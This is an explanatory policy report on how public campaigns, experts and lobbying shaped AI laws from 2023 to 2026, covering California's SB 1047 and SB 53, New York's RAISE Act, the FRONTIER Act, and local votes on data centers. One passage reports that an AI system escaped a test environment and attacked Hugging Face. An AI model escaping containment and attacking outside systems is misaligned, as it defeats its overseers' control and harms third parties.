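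Judge-Lord also describes a case in which comments seem to have mattered. In the early 2000s the Federal Trade Commission proposed a "Do Not Call" rule to curb telemarketing, and its officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to kill it. Thousands of people wrote in support. Officials said this "scared off" those legislators, and Congress passed a law the next year confirming the agency's authority. The comments protected a rule the agency already wanted. In 2014 the FCC's commenters wanted more than its draft offered, but the president supported them. In 2017 neither the agency nor the president did.

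Research on AI regulation has looked more at the quality of comments than the quantity. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed comments shorter than two pages, and also removed mass campaigns, partly because earlier research had found that these have little influence. This left 2,664 comments, so the study covers few of the ordinary people who wrote in.

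For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Companies therefore did not overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments, though they can also lobby officials and testify to Congress.

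The researchers could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to one. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. A well-documented comment probably has a better chance than a form letter of influencing the details of a rule, but an agency can cite it and still reject its advice.

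### Outcomes for net neutrality

| Question | Federal rules | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | Yes. The FCC adopted rules in 2010, 2015 and 2024. | Yes, a statute in 2018. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | Yes in 2015, including reclassification and a ban on paid priority. | Yes, after legislators restored the protections that a committee had removed. |
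| Did officials enforce it? | Hardly. Pai closed the main inquiry in 2017, and the 2024 rules never took effect. | The state has done little publicly, but AT&T ended a program that the law forbids. |
| Did it last? | No. The 2015 rules applied for three years, and the Sixth Circuit struck down their replacement. | So far. It survived the courts, but federal funding terms forbid the state to enforce it. |

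## Frontier AI safety laws, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers usually define by the computing used to train them and the developer's revenue. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the companies building these models to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents. All three laws are milder than SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, and several attempts in Congress to stop the states from passing their own have failed.

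### SB 1047 and the veto

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That October, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's net neutrality law, used the same threshold in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024.

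The bill covered models that exceeded that threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a company that failed to take such care.

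Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write it and campaigned for it. They were Economic Security California Action, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

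OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Other opponents said the bill would stop companies from publishing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, because a developer could not control what strangers did with them. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Their opposition made a veto politically safe for a Democratic governor, though they were not responding to large numbers of letters from voters.

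Wiener made concessions on the bill in August 2024, mostly in response to the AI company Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to it. He also changed the bill so that the attorney general could not seek penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The other large companies still opposed the bill, but both houses passed it by about three to one.

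Supporters and opponents of the bill each had a poll that favored their position. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions, and 70% were in favor. The Chamber of Commerce told them that a new agency would decide how companies could develop AI and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 28% were in favor and 46% against. The Chamber's question was more misleading, since very few startups could afford a $100 million training run. The 42-point gap in support suggests that most people had no settled view of the bill and were reacting to the description they had just read.

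Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it ignored how people used models and covered only the largest ones, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. An override required two-thirds of each house, and the legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. Majority support in a poll did not threaten Newsom, because he could not run for governor again and few voters followed the issue. Mactaggart's 2018 initiative had been a threat because it gave voters a way to pass a privacy law themselves.

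### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked three scholars to advise the state on rules for AI: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their study made a law more likely, although commissioning a study after a veto is a common way to bury a proposal.

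Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March and the final version in June. They took no position on any bill. They recommended that companies publish information about their safety practices and pre-release testing, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that the state set up a system for reporting incidents. They also argued that governments could rely on simulations and the history of other industries as well as on harms that had already happened. This weakened a common objection to SB 1047, that the dangers were speculative.

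The report contained little that a mass campaign had asked for, and public opinion played a small part in it. It cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% were worried and 17% pessimistic about generative AI, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. Bommasani and colleagues described these responses as divided.

In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a modest new bill that protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which he presented as a way to carry out the report's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

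The order of events is good evidence that the report influenced both the bill's text and Newsom's decision to sign it, since he would have found it awkward to reject advice he had commissioned. But Wiener had also removed what companies disliked most. SB 53 does not require companies to prevent harm or to be able to shut a model down. Wiener's July version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but he dropped them in September. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law's provisions on safety and liability.

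Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but this does not explain why he signed SB 53, which has the same limit and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The main differences were that SB 53 imposed much lighter duties and that companies resisted it less, with Anthropic endorsing it. Most leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the law mainly required them to keep doing so and to follow what they had published. It still made those voluntary promises binding, so a company can no longer drop its framework when a competitor does.

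### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The version the legislature passed barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

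Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign New York's RAISE Act, and companies lobbied her in the meantime. She proposed replacing most of its text with that of SB 53, California's law. In December more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on technology, asked her to sign the bill unchanged. She signed it that month, but only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The sponsors did keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

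Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, the bill was based on the California and New York models and was part of a state-led push for a national framework. It went further than both by requiring an outside auditor to check every year whether a company is complying and to share the findings with the state.

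Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a lobby group for startups, objected to the law's audits but said the rest of it was "very close" to SB 53 (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*). Critics also said the leading AI companies wanted the law because smaller rivals would find it harder to comply. Both complaints could be true, since an auditor costs a large company relatively little.

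| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers, much as in California | Few differences from California and New York |
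| Main duties | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, a safety plan, ability to shut down, annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Adopt safety policies, pass annual outside audits, report incidents within three days, or 24 hours if there is immediate danger |
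| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Few differences from California and New York |
| What bargaining removed | A new agency, criminal penalties, most lawsuits before harm occurs | Annual audits from 2030 | The ban on releasing dangerous models, and fines of up to $30 million | Audits stayed in despite objections from startups |

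### Citizens and insiders in the state laws

Small advocacy groups did more than the wider public to bring about California's SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, as they had SB 1047. During its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI evidently took Encode seriously enough to subpoena its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, for his messages about SB 53. These groups are organized citizens, but they have professional staff and philanthropic funding, and most Californians had never heard of them.

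As a rough estimate, SB 53 had a 55% chance of passing in 2025 with the advocacy groups' involvement and perhaps 20% without it. Letters from ordinary voters and favorable polls probably added about five percentage points. The rest depended on a committed senator, the expert report, and companies that could accept the text. No scandal helped the bill the way Haugen's documents helped the push for children's safety.

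In New York, parents joined the campaign late and did not get what they asked for, since Hochul changed the bill. They may have made it harder for her to veto it or copy California's law word for word. But the sponsors also had bargaining power, because both houses passed the bill by large margins. In Illinois, officials gave most of the public explanations for the law. Pritzker said at the signing that the state had to act because the federal government had not, and House Speaker Emanuel Welch spoke of AI's effects on work, health and democracy.

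Citizens have also tried to help enforce the laws. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could only complain, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue over safety frameworks. Noyb, by contrast, can take a complaint about personal data to a regulator that must handle it, and can go to court if the regulator does nothing.

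### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

States have been much more active on AI than Congress. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) reports that the number of state AI laws, on all subjects, rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Companies and Republican leaders wanted Congress to preempt state laws. Companies said they could not comply with fifty different sets of rules, and Republican leaders said the rules would help China catch up. Opponents replied that Congress had not written any rules to replace the state laws.

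In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by a single vote. Senators cannot filibuster a budget bill, so this was probably the best chance supporters would get to block state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states would lose federal broadband money if they regulated AI.

Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, children's safety groups, bereaved parents and conservative activists such as Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican sponsor of KOSA, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and musicians' voices, but abandoned it after many of these opponents said the exceptions were too weak. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Cruz voted with the majority.

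Senators opposed the ban on state AI laws less strongly than the vote suggests. Most Republicans had been ready to pass the budget bill with the ban in it, and voted against the ban only once it was sure to lose. Outside pressure may have cut the ban's chance of becoming law from about 50% to 15%. Much of that pressure came from governors and attorneys general who wanted to keep their own powers, but parents and activists made the ban an issue that Blackburn, who announced a run for governor of Tennessee the following month, could not ignore.

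*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. They planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes, but dropped the plan in early December after both parties objected. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered burdensome.

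An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or a judge to override one. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national standard. It later tried and failed to get limits on state AI laws in exchange for supporting KOSA. Gaikwad and colleagues note that Congress had still not enacted preemption by November 2026.

### Why stopping a law is easier than passing one

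Public pressure failed to get SB 1047 signed but helped to defeat a measure that the president, House leaders and much of the industry supported. The main reason for the difference is that passing a bill requires more people to agree than blocking one does. Suppose a bill must clear six hurdles, such as committees, floor votes and a signature, and has a 70% chance at each. Its overall chance of passing is about 12%. If opponents reduce its chance at just one hurdle to 10%, the overall chance falls below 2%.

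In July 2025, opponents of federal preemption of state AI laws needed to win over only a few Republican senators, and opponents of California's SB 1047 had needed only Governor Newsom to veto it. The campaign against SOPA and PIPA had the same advantage in 2012.

The defeat of the ten-year ban left states free to enact SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but legislators still had to write them and governors still had to sign them. The defense bill and the executive order reopened the dispute within six months. The 99–1 vote is therefore strong evidence that organized opposition can protect state authority, but weak evidence that it can produce a federal safety law.

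### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

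House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

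The sponsors then took the frontier safety provisions out of the larger draft, revised them, and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three levels of duties, and companies at each level must also meet the duties of the levels below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
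| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pass an annual independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion in three years | Give a licensed outside organization continuous access to check whether its safeguards are adequate |

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, far more than under any of the state laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* had pointed out that the June draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency the power to veto a model's release. The July bill moved some way toward such a power, with a provision that had no equivalent in SB 1047. If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use for 90 days at a time. The company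 could challenge the order in court, but breaking it would cost up to $10 million a day.

In return, states would no longer be able to impose their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people use AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, argues that this bargain has a dangerous gap, because if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, as judges have done with laws that NetChoice challenged, the ban on state rules would remain in force without them. It says one added sentence would fix this.

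The FRONTIER Act drew more attention because, in the week it was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said that companies should not be able to keep such incidents "behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The incident did not cause the bill, which had been drafted seven weeks earlier, but it did lead to demands for more. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models and called for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

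In September, AI executives themselves warned of serious dangers. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police", and Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On September 16, a day after Johnson's remarks, ten members of Congress from both parties wrote to House leaders, urging them to act and calling the recent incidents "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But the bill's supporters in the House were ordinary members, while the Speaker, who controls which bills reach the floor, saw no need for federal rules.

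PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributed a surge of Democratic bills in June to constituents' growing worries about jobs, cyberattacks and data centers. Few of these concerns were about the catastrophic risks that the FRONTIER Act addresses, so legislators could respond to them without supporting the act. Competing proposals also split support. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, and the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted models to have a "kill switch".

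The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act expires in early January 2027, and its chance of passing before then is under 2%.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill for the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. She writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that the first version had seemed the best supporters could hope for under Republicans. The new one would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require those companies to report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model whose developer had not dealt with a catastrophic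 risk. It would also address AI systems that improve themselves. Trump could still veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

### Europe's AI Act and Colorado's retreat

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the American state laws. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and Parliament added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, but Parliament refused. Since August 2025 providers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to pose a systemic risk. Their providers must also test for dangers, reduce them, secure the models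 and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2026 amendment, the companion to the Digital Omnibus, left the main duties for general-purpose models in place but postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028. Companies had asked for the delay, and more than 100 civil society groups had opposed the Commission's plans.

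Colorado passed a strict AI law in 2024 but replaced it before anyone had to obey it. The law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it. Companies lobbied for changes, but legislators could not agree on any in 2025 and postponed the law until June 2026. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. The version that replaced it in May drops the duty of care and relies mostly on telling people when automated systems help make decisions about them, and on letting them correct errors and ask for human review. Consumer and labor groups had won the original law but could not keep it once the governor, the companies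 and the federal government all wanted it changed.

### Outcomes for frontier AI

| Question | California | New York and Illinois | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | Yes, SB 53 in 2025, after the veto of SB 1047. | Yes, in December 2025 and July 2026. | No. It also failed to override the state laws. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | Partly. Companies must publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but have no duty to prevent harm. | Partly. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. Illinois kept annual audits. | No law to judge. The FRONTIER Act would add audits and emergency powers but override the state rules. |
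| Did officials enforce it? | Too early to judge. The law has applied since January 2026, and only the attorney general can sue over safety frameworks. | Not yet. Both laws take effect in January 2027, and Illinois gives companies a year to comply. | No law to enforce. |
| Did it last? | So far, but federal preemption remains a threat. | So far. Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act, according to Trahan. | No law to preserve. |

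## Data centers, campaign money and the 2026 US elections

Few voters had a say in the frontier AI laws, but in 2026 Americans in dozens of towns voted directly on data centers, the buildings full of servers that companies use to train and run AI models. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose the more restrictive option in 40. Democrats won both chambers of Congress the same day, after a campaign in which political committees funded largely by AI executives, investors and companies spent $79 million.

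### Forty-one local votes

Ohio held 21 of the votes, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin held one each. The table uses the breakdown in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
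| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Requirement that voters approve certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning of land for data centers | 4 | Rejected |
| Other measures that would have helped data centers | 2 | Rejected |
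| Extra review of industrial projects, including data centers | 1 | Rejected |

The last row is the exception, a vote in Harwood, North Dakota. Of the other 40 measures, 31 had legal force and nine were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. Some of the 31 only kept things as they were. For example, voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the permitted uses of one area of land.

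Several of the new rules are strict. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A single large project can need 30 times as much. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve any project costing over $450 million on a former industrial site where a developer had proposed a data center.

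Across all the measures, 77% of voters voted against data center development, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Sunbury's ban passed with more than 70% of the vote. Earlier in the year, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, had approved a permanent ban. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must ask them before it creates a tax district worth more than $10 million. Such districts are a common way to subsidize large projects.

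Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution, the loss of land and their lack of a say in what companies built nearby. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time. Supporters of the projects promised jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

Food companies had defeated GMO labels partly by telling voters that labels would raise their grocery bills. In the data center votes, it was the industry's opponents who could use the argument about household bills. Voters approved 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 permissive ones, so they were not simply rejecting whatever they were unsure about, as people often do with ballot measures.

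Still, the 40 victories exaggerate how often an American town would vote against a data center, because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the initiatives, and people do that where a project is already unpopular. But a Gallup poll, cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), found that 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area. In September 2025 a poll for the climate news site Heatmap had found the public evenly split on data centers, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

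### State moratoria

Public opposition also reached state governments. By August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced bills to temporarily halt new data center projects, and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The firm estimates that local action had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects, though delayed projects may still go ahead, perhaps in other counties.

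Maine's legislature passed a moratorium first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Campaigners then turned to local ballots, and three communities approved six-month moratoriums in November. Hannah Pingree, who was elected to succeed Mills, has called for a statewide pause.

New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, but on July 14 she issued an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium in force. Her order covers data centers of at least 50 megawatts, while the bill would cover those above 20. Under the order, the state's environmental agency must stop reviewing incomplete permit applications while another agency studies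 the effects of data centers on power, water, air and noise. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) adds that the order does not affect local permits and exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

Hochul had treated the RAISE Act in much the same way, accepting the legislature's aim but narrowing its terms. *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reported in September that about 200 people had gathered near Ithaca to ask her to sign the stricter bill. She had still not signed it on December 2, when state senator Kristen Gonzalez and others rallied for it again, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). A governor can withdraw an executive order without the legislature, so campaigners have good reason to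 want a statute.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had spent years courting business. On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main power grid and said that none could move forward until it was finished. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) cites demand as the reason. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers. Developers must disclose their tax breaks, water use, power supply and owners. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December.

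Public pressure explains New York's order better than it explains the one in Texas. Hochul faced a popular bill and a November election, and opposition to data centers raised the chance of a statewide pause in 2026 from perhaps 10% to about 70%. Texas officials needed a way to sort serious requests from speculative ones even without public pressure, because the grid operator could not have connected 474 gigawatts. But Abbott also asked about noise, lighting and traffic, which neighbors complain about but which do not affect the grid. The pressure may have raised the chance of a formal halt there from 25% to 45%.

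Other states made data centers pay more instead of stopping them. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey passed laws to protect other electricity customers from the cost. Pennsylvania now requires developers to fund their own energy infrastructure and to get a local government's consent before the state issues permits.

### Lawsuits and withdrawn bans

Developers have sued over local bans, arguing that officials exceeded their authority or violated rights to due process and equal protection (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*). They have won several times. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to pass a moratorium, repealed it in June after a lawsuit and gave developers a checklist of requirements instead (Goldenstein 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). In September a California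 judge ruled against Imperial County's emergency moratorium because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare (Dodd 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

A ban can also fail because it comes too late. Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a one-year moratorium after a developer had spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt project, and a state judge exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. In Nashville, however, a federal judge dismissed most of a suit by the developer DC BLOX against the city's moratorium, according to Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company can sue again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

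Some proposals never reached the voters. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Ohio, campaigners began a petition for a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts and needed 413,487 signatures by July 1, but Ohioans voted only on local measures in November. Measures that pass may still be overturned. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes a case in which business groups sued over a city's referendum, and the judge let the vote proceed but warned that the result might not stand.

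These cases mostly concern moratoriums that county boards or city councils adopted quickly. A ban that voters write into a city charter may be harder to challenge in court for lack of evidence or proper procedure, but most of the November measures are too new for courts to have tested them.

### Local power over buildings, and its limits

Data centers are the clearest case of ordinary citizens imposing binding rules on AI companies. Residents wrote many of the rules, and companies that break them cannot build. In a town where residents had gathered the required signatures, the chance of a binding limit in 2026 was perhaps 10% without their campaign and 90% with it.

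Opponents of a data center have an advantage over campaigners for model safety because a developer needs permission to build on a particular piece of land. The local officials who give that permission live among the people who object. The project's downsides are also local and easy to see, while most of the benefits go to AI users and shareholders elsewhere.

The results are much weaker evidence that the public wants safety rules for AI models. Voters were deciding about power bills, water and land, and someone who expects AI to be harmless had as much reason to vote for a ban as someone who fears it. A ban on data centers also doesn't regulate the models themselves. If a company trains a model in Texas because Ohio turned it away, Ohioans can still use that model and be harmed by its failures. Some opponents of data centers undoubtedly dislike AI itself, but none of the 41 measures required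 a company to test a model, report an incident or publish a safety plan.

| Question | Local measures | State moratoria |
|---|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | Yes. More than 100 local governments had acted by August, and 31 of the 40 restrictive results in November had legal force. | Yes, in New York and Texas by governors' orders. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | Mostly, because residents wrote many of the measures. | Partly. New York's order covers fewer data centers than the legislature's bill, and the Texas pause depends on an audit. |
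| Did officials enforce it? | Too early to judge for the November measures. | New York has paused permit reviews and Texas has paused grid connections. |
| Did it last? | Uncertain. Lawsuits ended or weakened several moratoriums. | Both pauses are temporary by design. |

### The AI industry's super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Their model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward allies in both parties.

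Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and favors stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Because much of Public First's support comes from one AI developer, its spending is poor evidence of what the public wants, even though its position is closer to poll results. The Campaign Legal Center,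 which wants limits on money in politics, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and executives to political groups on both sides, and argues that this drowns out ordinary voters.

### The Bores race

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

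Leading the Future could present Bores's defeat as a warning to other legislators, because a sponsor of a frontier AI law had drawn millions in hostile advertising and lost. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not get an opponent of regulation into the seat, and Bores's law remained in place after his defeat. Bores's supporters outspent his attackers by nearly two to one, which suggests that neither side's money decided the result.

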